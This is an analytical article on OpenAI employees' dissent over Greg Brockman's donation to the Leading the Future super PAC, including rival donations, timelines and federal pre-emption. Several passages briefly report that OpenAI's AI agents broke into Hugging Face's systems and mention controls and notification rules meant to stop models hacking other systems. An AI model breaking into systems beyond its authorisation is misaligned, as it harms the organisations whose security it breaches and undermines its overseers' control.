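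By May, employees were taking their concerns to Lehane's global affairs team. One employee told Transformer that colleagues had asked about OpenAI's links to LTF and about some of the company's policy decisions. The employee said they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting that month to clarify the relationship with the super PAC. That unnamed employee is the only source for the account. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), an article for the business magazine Inc., also described the meeting but cited no second witness.

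Besides complaining about Brockman's donation, employees had expressed disappointment that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger Illinois bill. Transformer reported this sequence but did not show that the employees' disappointment caused the change.

LTF's methods also drew bad publicity that spring. In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for the nonprofit Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. A week earlier, the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. LTF replied that an outside vendor had used the platform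 without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor.

Nobody has published a full list of what employees raised with Lehane, so it is unclear how much they discussed these tactics at the meeting. Jason Wolfe, an employee who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), had these tactics or similar ones in mind when he said in June that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF".

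### The ten-day thread in June

The thread began on 1 June, when strategy chief Jason Kwon previewed the company's post about LTF. Some employees welcomed the post publicly. Wolfe said he was happy that OpenAI had published it, and Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said that employees could now show congressional staff a post stating that no outside group spoke for the company. Jain's remark suggests that researchers knew how often people in Washington confused LTF with OpenAI.

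Jain also read the post as a criticism of LTF's tactics. The post said groups advocating on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). It did not accuse LTF of astroturfing, but employees who had followed the news could connect the remark to LTF.

According to Lovely, an employee argued on Slack that aggressive politics could drive researchers to Anthropic, and the message received 24 "agree" reactions. Employees also worried about damage to OpenAI's brand and about its ability to keep staff. Kwon replied on 2 June, but the discussion continued for another nine days.

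The argument that LTF would drive researchers away from OpenAI was well suited to executives, who would want to keep those researchers whatever they thought of AI laws. If employees had argued only that LTF was wrong about regulation, executives could simply have disagreed. The retention argument also applied whether or not the donation was personal, since a researcher might leave over the president's private spending as readily as over the company's.

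Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that wants more disclosure of corporate political spending, made a similar point to Fearn about reputation. He said that top executives' contributions can pose a serious risk to a company, and that boards should consider the consequences when an executive's private politics overlaps with the company's business.

Within days of OpenAI's post, while the thread was still running, Build American AI, part of LTF's network, admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. One of them, "John Doomer", posed as an extreme opponent of AI. According to Obsolete, it had posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

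On 11 June, someone shared an article in the thread. Its contents suggest it was the Transformer article that also quoted Wolfe and Jain. It reported Nathan Leamer's claim that OpenAI was one of Build American AI's four funders, and argued that OpenAI's post, which had reassured some employees ten days earlier, had left out Lehane's part in creating LTF. Brockman then joined the thread and wrote that he and his wife had no plans to give more.

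### How many employees agreed

Lovely's article is the most detailed account of the dispute, but it relies on selected messages. Whoever supplied them may have left out replies that defended Brockman or showed that most people had lost interest. Semafor had to paraphrase what employees wrote, so readers cannot judge the tone or see how carefully employees qualified their claims.

Lovely's own newsletter, Obsolete, argued in September that OpenAI's leaders were putting layers between the company and LTF's "dirty tricks" because some employees objected to those tactics. A reporter who already believes that employees can constrain OpenAI may give more weight to messages that show them doing it. This does not make the Semafor report inaccurate, and the sentences that appear in both it and the New York Times' account match.

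The 24 "agree" reactions are even harder to interpret. Slack lets each user add a particular reaction to a message only once, so they came from 24 people. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and many of them may never have opened the thread. Some who agreed may have stayed silent because colleagues and managers can see who reacted. Those who disagreed would have had to add a different reaction or write a reply. The author was therefore not alone, but the reactions can't be used to estimate what share of the company felt the same way.

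*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about AI development. The petition was not about LTF, so the signatures don't measure opposition to Brockman's gift, but they show that hundreds of employees were willing to take a collective position on AI.

Other employees thought critics were blaming the wrong organisation. An employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that it was "definitely a mistake" to equate Leading the Future (LTF) with OpenAI's global affairs team, because the two had opposite views on some issues. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, said he knew of no relationship between the company and Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom LTF was trying to defeat. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, replied to Roon that, as he understood it, LTF would not exist in its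 current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could end it. Page invited corrections, and Obsolete noted that nobody offered any.

In the remarks Obsolete quoted, Roon and Achiam defended OpenAI but not LTF. Employees could believe that the company had nothing to do with the super PAC and still dislike what the super PAC did.

### What employees gave to the other side

On 15 July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had also donated more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC formed to counter LTF. The news site Implicator counted one former employee among the donors as well.

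Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of this, the great majority of the group's money from inside OpenAI. Three other researchers, Wolfe, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each. These four gifts come to $215,000, so the remaining donors cannot have added much to the reported total.

Cerón Uribe explained the gift to WIRED by saying that four years of work on safety might come to nothing without rules to hold private companies to account. A method for making AI safer has little effect if companies are free to ignore it, and Cerón Uribe believed that Brockman and other technology billionaires were trying to keep AI unregulated.

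Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.48 million supporting Bores in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Cerón Uribe also gave directly to three campaigns: $7,000 to Bores, $7,000 to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, and $14,000 to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law. Fearn put the total at $428,000 or more. The gift to Wiener is twice the usual limit on one person's donations to a candidate for the primary and general elections combined, so the campaign may have had to refund or reassign half of it, or the records may count some of it twice.

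| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seven current employees, including Cerón Uribe | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 |
| Cerón Uribe | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| People listing OpenAI as their employer | The Bores, Wiener and Rutinel campaigns | About $220,000 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |

The employees in the table gave about $635,000 in total to the other side, roughly two-thirds of it from Cerón Uribe. The Brockmans gave LTF about 39 times that amount, and about 116 times what the seven employees gave to Guardrails Alliance.

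The gap exists partly because the law limits individuals to giving a federal candidate $3,500 per election but does not limit gifts to super PACs. As of early June, Transformer's tally of FEC records listed eleven people at OpenAI who had given a total of $103,050 to Bores and Wiener. Six gave to both men, and most of the gifts were for $7,000, the maximum for a primary and a general election combined. Nearly all of the donors were researchers or engineers.

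In that tally, Brockman was the only person at OpenAI who had given to LTF. The lack of other donors is weak evidence of what employees thought, because supporters could see that the group already had plenty of money. Still, a $7,000 gift is stronger evidence of conviction than a reaction on Slack, because the donor spends real money and the FEC publishes their name and employer.

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that OpenAI's top-giving employees had opposed Brockman's side in the Bores race, while Anthropic's workers and executives gave in the same direction. The OpenAI employees who donated most were therefore already closer politically to Anthropic's leaders than to their own president. This makes the warning in the Slack thread more plausible, although backing the same candidates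 as a competitor does not mean they wanted to work there.

When Guardrails Alliance launched in June, Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million super PAC backed by technology workers and unions. The group hoped to raise $15 million by the end of the election cycle. It reported receipts of $741,778 up to 30 June, compared with about $75.8 million for LTF. Both groups' reported receipts were well below their announced sizes. If Cerón Uribe's gift is included in the $741,778, as Fearn's account implies, one OpenAI engineer had supplied more than a quarter of Guardrails Alliance's money.

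### Why researchers have bargaining power

Leading AI researchers have bargaining power because they are hard to replace and can easily find another job. Few people have experience building or testing the most advanced models, and several wealthy companies compete to hire them. A researcher who leaves OpenAI takes knowledge that a replacement may need months to acquire, and one who joins Anthropic brings that knowledge to OpenAI's closest competitor.

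Companies can often keep staff by paying more, but this works less well when the complaint is about politics. A researcher choosing between companies with similar pay and work may decide on other grounds, such as how seriously their leaders take safety or which laws they support. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that defends state AI laws, while OpenAI's president had given $25 million to one that wants to override them. Researchers who cared about those laws could compare the two companies on that basis.

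OpenAI already had reason to worry about departures. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported in July that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. It was the latest in a series of exits as OpenAI prepared to go public, and several former employees had already gone to Anthropic. Chang did not connect any of these departures with LTF.

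The planned share sale gives managers a reason to keep well-known researchers content, because investors may take their departure as a sign of trouble. But the sale may also weaken employees' bargaining power, because a threat to leave is less convincing from people who want to stay until they can sell their shares.

Obsolete argued that this bargaining power had also influenced how OpenAI handled its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was relatively open about the attack, in Obsolete's view, because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. Obsolete similarly reasoned that OpenAI would benefit from convincing its staff that it was not responsible for LTF, even if nobody else believed it. Kwon's decision to show employees the June post fits this theory, but companies often tell staff, as a courtesy, about sensitive announcements before the public hears of them, and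 Obsolete cited no internal document showing what OpenAI's leaders intended.

Researchers at other AI companies were also testing their influence. In May, after Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionise over concerns other than pay, Lovely wrote that AI workers' power was near its peak. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, had resigned in September with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

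This power also belongs mainly to people with rare skills, so an employee in a more common job who objected to LTF would have had much less of it.

### Whether open dissent reflects well on OpenAI

The dispute embarrassed OpenAI, but some observers saw a good side to it. Sneha Revanur, founder and president of the AI policy campaign group Encode, told Fearn that staff who gave to the other side evidently felt free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". Her praise carries some weight because Encode is not an ally of LTF. Its general counsel has publicly traced the super PAC's structure to Lehane's earlier work for the cryptocurrency industry.

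Several facts support Revanur's view. Employees questioned a senior executive at a meeting, argued with another on Slack and gave money to Brockman's opponents under their own names. OpenAI had explained Brockman's gift by saying that employees who donate speak only for themselves, and that principle protected Cerón Uribe's gifts equally. However, OpenAI could tolerate dissent without acting on it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not responded publicly to the employees' donations when Fearn's article appeared on 17 July.

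That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The following week, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that employees had previously been able to raise safety concerns and "disagree openly". They said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do so, and that nobody now knew where the limits were.

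The letter's description of OpenAI before the dismissals supports Revanur, and it comes from people who had reason to be angry with the company. Its claim about the effect on colleagues is harder to check from outside. The case also concerned the handling of information and work with outside safety organisations, rather than politics. Employees could object to Brockman's donation or give to his opponents without disclosing anything confidential, although whoever passed the Slack thread to reporters shared internal messages.

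## Why Brockman stopped giving

Employees complained about Leading the Future (LTF) from February 2026, and on 11 June Brockman told them that he had no plans to give it more. People who have linked the two events make claims of different strength:

- Employees caused the reversal. Without their objections, the Brockmans would have paid the second $25 million.
- Employees contributed to it. Their objections were one reason among several, and perhaps not a decisive one.
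- Employees objected, but Brockman decided for other reasons and would have stopped anyway.

The published evidence best supports the claim that OpenAI employees contributed to Brockman's decision to withhold the money. The stronger claim, that he would have given it if nobody at OpenAI had complained, may also be true, but nobody has published evidence for it.

### Who credits the employees

According to the headline of Lovely's Semafor article, employees "forced" Brockman to back down. The article's evidence is the Slack thread, in which employees warned of damage to OpenAI and Brockman replied with regret. The thread shows that he knew about the objections and felt he had to answer them. However, employees could not stop him from spending his own money, and although the reported messages include a warning that researchers might leave, they contain no ultimatum.

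Other outlets repeated the claim in stronger terms. Emarat Al Youm's *Fearing an Exodus of Talent to Anthropic* (2026), an Arabic article in an Emirati newspaper, described a successful rebellion by employees and researchers. It relied on the messages Semafor had published, so it is not independent evidence for the claim.

Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to the reversal, as Stan noted, which gives employees only part of the credit. The group also had a reason to favor this explanation, because it was asking OpenAI staff and others for money to oppose LTF, and donors are more likely to give if they believe that pressure works.

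Curi, writing for Axios, more cautiously listed Brockman's decision among examples of researchers' growing influence. She noted that some of them had openly criticised the group, but did not say that their criticism caused the decision. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed, saying that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

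### Brockman's own concerns

An unnamed source has said that Brockman had his own concerns about Leading the Future, separate from those of his employees. He was reportedly uneasy about its campaign against Alex Bores and had expected the group mostly to support its allies rather than attack opponents. This account makes Brockman look better than if he had simply given way to his staff, and outsiders can't tell how close the source was to the decision.

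LTF's spending makes the account plausible. The group spent $8 million on the Bores race, according to Fortune (2026), while Transformer put the whole network's spending on campaign advertisements at just over $18 million in early June. The figures cover slightly different periods, but the Bores race clearly took a large share of the money. Others with ties to the industry had similar objections. In the New York Times, John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, accused his old colleagues of using LTF to "intimidate politicians", according to a WIRED article reproduced by fast-feed.

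But Brockman should not have been surprised that LTF attacked opponents. The group had said openly that it would oppose politicians who threatened Americans' "ability to benefit from AI", according to a February WIRED report quoted by Ftrain. Its advertisements against Bores were also public by 20 February, the date of aggregoctt's copy of a Verge article.

In the same passage, WIRED cited "a person with direct knowledge of the matter" who said the Brockmans had pledged another $25 million for 2026. If that was accurate, the campaign against Bores had not yet led the couple to cancel. Brockman may have become uneasy as the spending grew, or he may already have been uneasy in February and still intended to pay.

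In the May interview, while LTF was still campaigning, Brockman said he did not agree with all of its spending decisions. This was the only public sign of his doubts before the message, and it was mild, since a donor can disagree with some of a group's choices and still fund it. It is unclear from the published accounts which decisions he meant, so the link to Bores depends on the anonymous reporting.

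The interview also doesn't show that his doubts were independent of his staff's. Employees had been complaining for about three months by then, and he could have adopted their criticisms or had the same ones himself.

Brockman may also have thought LTF no longer suited OpenAI. Transformer argued that each step the company took towards stronger safety standards moved it further from Andreessen Horowitz, LTF's largest donor. If Brockman was withholding money to change the group's direction, its softer line on state laws may have given him some of what he wanted. But he still told staff he had no plans to give more.

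### OpenAI's reputation and the QuitGPT boycott

In his message, Brockman explained his regret by saying that LTF kept reflecting on OpenAI and was distracting people there. Both reasons concern the company rather than LTF's aims or its treatment of Bores. The message is the most direct evidence of his motives, although he was writing to employees and had reason to emphasise what mattered to them.

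The damage to OpenAI had become more visible shortly before he wrote. On 28 May, Build American AI criticised part of an Illinois safety bill, and the Brockmans' political gifts began to draw new attention, according to Gizmodo. The following Monday, OpenAI published its statement distancing itself from LTF. Brockman could see that the company was having to spend time on a gift he called personal and explain it publicly.

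The QuitGPT boycott also hurt OpenAI's reputation. Its organisers claimed 700,000 pledges and pointed to a fall in ChatGPT's market share from 87 to 65 percent in a year. Everything-PR noted that new products from competitors had contributed to the decline, so the figure does not show how much of it the boycott caused.

Another weakness of the boycott as an explanation for the unpaid gift to LTF is that it began mainly as a response to the couple's donation to MAGA Inc. Attack of the Fanboy likewise described it as a reaction to Brockman's support for Trump. Withholding money from LTF would not undo the MAGA Inc. donation or end the government contracts that the organisers also opposed. The organisers even recommended Perplexity as an alternative to ChatGPT, although Perplexity had given LTF $100,000.

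Brockman also kept his decision private, and the public did not learn of it until 30 September. If he had wanted to win back customers or improve OpenAI's public image, he would have had reason to announce it. He may only have wanted to avoid making things worse, since a gift in the second quarter would have appeared in LTF's July report and prompted more news stories.

### Public hostility and the planned share sale

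Yildirim linked the decision to a wider backlash against AI and data centres, which had made association with LTF "almost poisonous" for candidates and politically damaging for AI companies. The backlash existed before June, but the Politico article she cited, which called LTF "the Death Star" of AI politics, appeared only in July.

Candidates had mixed feelings about LTF's help. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that Val Hoyle, a Democrat, distanced herself from the group after it endorsed her, then quickly reversed her position. Her reversal suggests that the group's support was still worth having, even if it embarrassed some recipients.

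In February, however, Brockman had treated public hostility as a reason to give. Gizmodo reported that he wanted to encourage government support for AI while it was getting bad press, and he cited Pew Research Center surveys showing public concern. If the same hostility explains why he stopped, he must have come to believe that LTF was not reducing it, or was adding to it. The revelations in May about its affiliate's paid influencers could have persuaded him, but he has not said so publicly.

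OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may also have influenced Brockman. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, wrote that the company was aiming for 2027. The sale gave Brockman a reason to stop funding LTF, because political controversy could make investors nervous, but also a reason to fund it, because strict regulation could make OpenAI less valuable. The Taiwanese financial site Cnyes, in *OpenAI's President Gives $25 Million to the Anti-Regulation Camp*, noted that the dispute over AI rules could affect both the cost of compliance and the share price.

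An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If other investors agreed, the share sale would have strengthened the employees' position. Nobody has reported that Brockman was thinking about the sale when he made his decision.

### What the dates can and cannot show

The two events to explain are the missed payment date of 31 March and the message of 11 June. A possible cause of either event must have come before it.

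| Possible cause | Date | Before 31 March? | Before 11 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' first complaints | By February | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisements against Bores | By 20 February | Yes | Yes |
| QuitGPT boycott | By mid-June | Unclear | Very probably |
| Campaigners' letter to House Democrats | 15 April | No | Yes |
| Employees' meeting with Lehane | May | No | Yes |
| New attention to the Brockmans' gifts | Late May | No | Yes |
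| Slack thread | From 1 June | No | Yes |
| Bores's defeat | 23 June | No | No |
| News of employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance | July | No | No |

Brockman was not responding to Bores's primary loss, which came twelve days after the message, though he could have been responding to the campaign, which had been running for months. The news of employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance also came too late to explain his decision.

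Other explanations can account for the message but not the missed payment, because they rely on events that happened after the quarter ended in March. In a letter dated two weeks later, in April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged five House Democrats to disavow LTF's support, calling the group's funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers". The employees met with Chris Lehane in May, and the Slack thread began in June.

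This is a problem for the simplest version of the story, in which Brockman was about to pay until the Slack thread stopped him. The gift was already more than two months late when the thread began. But the same dates fit several histories:

- Brockman may have decided before April not to pay, in which case the thread only prompted him to tell employees.
- He may have postponed the gift without deciding, and the meeting or the thread may then have settled the matter.
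- He may have missed the date for an unrelated reason and intended to pay until the June dispute changed his mind.

Employees could have influenced Brockman's decision in any of these cases. Even if he made it before April, he may have been responding to their February complaints. The missed payment shows that the best-documented protests came too late to explain the original delay, but it does not prove that he acted independently.

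The dates also can't distinguish the effect of the February complaints from that of Brockman's reported unease about Bores, because both could have affected him before the quarter ended. The dates don't show when he learned what employees thought, either. A complaint to a manager in February may not have reached him for weeks, or friends at the company may have warned him before anyone complained formally.

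Employees' objections probably played a part in Brockman's decision. The evidence for this goes beyond timing, since he announced his position in a thread where employees were objecting and said he regretted the distraction to them. But he might have made the same decision without pressure from staff, because of LTF's spending or the damage to OpenAI's name.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the Brockmans' private communications with LTF between January and June 2026. If they told the group in March that they were withholding the money because of its attacks on Bores, the employees' later protests could not have caused the decision. If they promised in May to pay by the end of June and then cancelled during the Slack thread, the claim that employees forced him would be much stronger. Bank instructions or messages to financial advisers could help date a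 cancellation, though they might not show the reason for it.

The full Slack thread and any messages between Brockman, Lehane and Jason Kwon could also show when Brockman learned of the complaints and whether executives warned him that particular researchers might leave. If the source who described Brockman's independent concerns gave an account under their own name, reporters could check when Brockman first expressed those concerns and to whom.

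The couple's future giving may offer a weaker clue. If they resume donating to LTF while it continues to attack candidates, it would seem less likely that they stopped because of unease about its methods, and more likely that they wanted to avoid trouble before the midterms. If they never give again, all the explanations would remain possible.

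## Brockman's call for federal safeguards and the group he funded

On 21 October 2026, three weeks after the public learned that the Brockmans had withheld their second payment, Rozen wrote that OpenAI's executives were calling for federal AI safety rules while Leading the Future (LTF) was spending millions to elect members of Congress who, in her words, "oppose restrictions on the technology". LTF had already received $25 million from OpenAI's president. AI safety advocates doubted that the executives really wanted the government to regulate them.

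As an argument, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Greg Brockman publicly supports federal safeguards for AI.
2. LTF works against such safeguards.
3. Brockman funded LTF.
4. Therefore, his support for safeguards is insincere.

Rozen did not draw the conclusion herself. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance came closest, telling her that some industry leaders want to "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Nobody disputes the third premise, but the first two are less certain. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would need more support, because people sometimes change their minds or fund groups they only partly agree with.

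### The White House accord

According to the headline of Rozen's article, OpenAI's president "urges AI safeguards". Her evidence is that Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord followed months of scrutiny of AI companies after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

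Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump signed too. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document has four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced kind:

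- Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any cyber, biological or chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

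The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump did say he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would monitor the whole effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They added that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

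The accord mentions legislation only as a possibility, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Signing that sentence is a much weaker step than urging Congress to pass a law. On the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development and rejected calls for "guardrails". Duball described the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress cannot agree on any.

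Brockman's signature on this document is weak evidence of which laws he wants. Someone who wanted no binding rules could have signed it, as could someone who wanted strict rules but accepted what was offered. Amodei also signed it, although he and Anthropic had given money to the other side of the political fight over AI laws.

### What OpenAI asked for in September

OpenAI had gone much further three weeks before the accord. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The accord Brockman signed later that month contained only voluntary commitments.

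Lehane wanted a federal law with common tests for advanced models, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. The law would also have the government track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human direction. The safety requirements would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, not to start-ups or small developers. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

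He also proposed requiring a company to notify another organisation promptly in writing if, during development or testing, the company's model gets around that organisation's security without permission and gains significant access to its protected systems. This requirement appears to fit the Hugging Face case.

Until Congress acted, Lehane wanted states to keep passing laws. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor, Gavin Newsom:

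| Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it |

Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* described it as a way around Congress, in which large states adopt similar rules that together serve as a national standard.

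OpenAI had asked for less in a 2025 letter to Newsom. It wanted California to let companies follow federal and global safety guidelines, and it warned against state requirements that duplicated them. Lehane acknowledged some of the change, writing that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered them because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

Critics can reasonably ask what the company gave up by offering this support. Calling for a federal law carries little risk when the president opposes one and Congress is deadlocked. The four California bills were much closer to taking effect, but OpenAI announced its support after legislators had voted. Lehane is also an awkward messenger because he helped create LTF.

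### Brockman's own statements

Lehane's post mentions Brockman only as the source of the phrase "defenders window". Brockman used it to describe a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. Lehane made the comparison with regulation himself.

In another prominent statement that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would slow AI down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). On the day of the accord, he told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. Altman, not Brockman, made these promises, and they concern OpenAI's own conduct.

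Brockman has spoken in favour of regulation before, though in general terms. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, he discussed AI with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and stressed the importance of safety and regulation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation*, he wanted rules for frontier AI that would not slow open-source development. In 2025 he wrote on X that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation" and that it means being thoughtful.

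So the first premise is true of OpenAI but only loosely true of Brockman. He has said for years that some regulation is compatible with progress in AI, but in these remarks he did not ask Congress for a particular law or name a requirement he would accept. Because he is OpenAI's president, he presumably supports, or at least tolerates, its published policy.

This gap matters because the charge could be aimed at either OpenAI or Brockman. OpenAI clearly called for federal safeguards, but the money was the Brockmans' own, and his personal calls for safeguards are few and vague. Critics who question what "OpenAI executives" want are combining the company's policy with one executive's donation. That is partly fair, since Brockman helps run OpenAI and could object if it campaigned for laws he hoped to defeat.

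### What pre-emption would do

Whether the national framework LTF wants would work against safeguards depends on what it would require and how much state law it would displace.

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called federal pre-emption, and it can stop states from enforcing existing rules as well as passing new ones. Congress can write it into a statute explicitly. Courts can also infer it, for example where nobody could obey both laws or where federal rules are so thorough that they leave states no room to add their own.

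Many federal laws set only a minimum. For example, states may require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage, and many do. Other federal laws also set a maximum. For certain medical devices, states may not impose safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

Suppose that a state requires outside audits of advanced AI models. Congress could affect that law in several ways.

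| What Congress enacts | Effect on the state's audits | What developers must do nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish safety plans, and states may require more | The audits continue | Publish plans |
| Developers must pass federal audits, and states may not regulate the same risks | Federal audits replace them | Pass audits |
| Developers must publish safety plans, and states may not require more | The audits end | Publish plans |
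| States may not regulate AI, and there are no federal requirements | The audits end | Nothing |

Supporters of any of the first three laws could say they want a "national framework", although only the second and third would override the state's audits. The second would extend audits to the whole country, while the third would abolish them where they existed. Two people can therefore agree that a national framework should override state law but disagree about most of what developers would have to do.

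OpenAI has asked for something close to the second law. In its 3 June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported pre-empting state laws once Congress had put a comprehensive federal framework in place, and only laws on the same frontier safety risks. State rules on other subjects, such as children's use of chatbots, would presumably survive. The framework would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models.

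The White House has proposed what appears to be a lighter framework. It would pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

LTF's support for pre-emption therefore does not by itself put it in conflict with OpenAI. Both differ on this from Amodei, who has called overriding state rules "too blunt", though Anthropic would accept pre-emption alongside stronger federal safeguards.

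### How strict a law LTF wants

LTF calls for "strong, responsible" rules that do not "unduly" constrain AI, without specifying how strict the rules should be, so both sides could claim a given bill fits.

Journalists have generally expected LTF to favour light rules. When the group launched, Fortune wrote that it would align with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whose approach to regulation favoured private industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described its backers as seeking allies in Congress who support "lighter regulation". That would still allow some regulation, though probably less than Lehane requested in September.

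The clearest conflict is over audits. Build American AI objected to mandatory outside audits of advanced models in May, whereas OpenAI wanted Congress to require independent assessments by September. The nonprofit objected to new rules that month partly because, as it warned in a post quoted by Gizmodo, they could be ineffective if bureaucracies without enough AI expertise had to run them. An expert federal body might answer that objection, so the nonprofit could in principle accept federal audits after opposing a state's version, though it has not been reported as doing so.

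LTF's campaign against Alex Bores is also evidence for the second premise. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI now cites as a model for other states, and in Congress he would have voted on federal rules. But the final act was milder than the bill he had championed. According to techyes, last-minute lobbying had weakened it, and Axios credited OpenAI with influencing the law. A group could, without contradiction, accept the final act and still oppose a candidate who had wanted more.

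The second premise is therefore partly true. LTF has fought a prominent supporter of stricter rules, and its nonprofit has opposed a requirement that OpenAI later wanted. LTF says it does not oppose every federal safeguard, and neither fact shows that it does.

### Barr, Letlow and McKinney

Rozen counted at least 48 House and Senate races that LTF was trying to influence, and described the positions of three Republicans it supported.

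In March, Andy Barr, who was running for the Senate in Kentucky, told the Lexington Herald-Leader that he supported federal legislation to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. His support for pre-emption leaves open what, if anything, he would put in place of the state rules. It is consistent with voting for the law that OpenAI wants or for one that requires nothing of developers.

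Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, a House candidate in Washington state, say on their campaign websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of the AI sector. The phrase is too general to show where they stand on any bill, whether they would consider mandatory testing of a few companies' most advanced models heavy-handed, or whether they favour pre-emption.

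Rozen wrote that LTF "sent funds to" Letlow and McKinney. Super PACs cannot legally give money to candidates, so she presumably meant independent expenditures, most likely through American Mission.

None of the three statements amounts to opposing all federal safeguards, and Rozen's description of candidates who "oppose restrictions on the technology" is stronger than these examples support. Still, candidates who campaign against heavy-handed regulation are probably less likely than others to vote for mandatory audits. LTF also chose whom to support and had good reason to prefer candidates whose votes would suit its donors.

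Three Republicans are also a small sample of 48 races, and an unrepresentative one because LTF supports Democrats too. It would be better to ask every candidate LTF backed whether they would vote for mandatory federal testing and independent audits of frontier models. The second premise would look weak if most said yes, but if most said no, LTF's talk of a strong national framework would be hard to believe.

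### A change of mind or a contradiction

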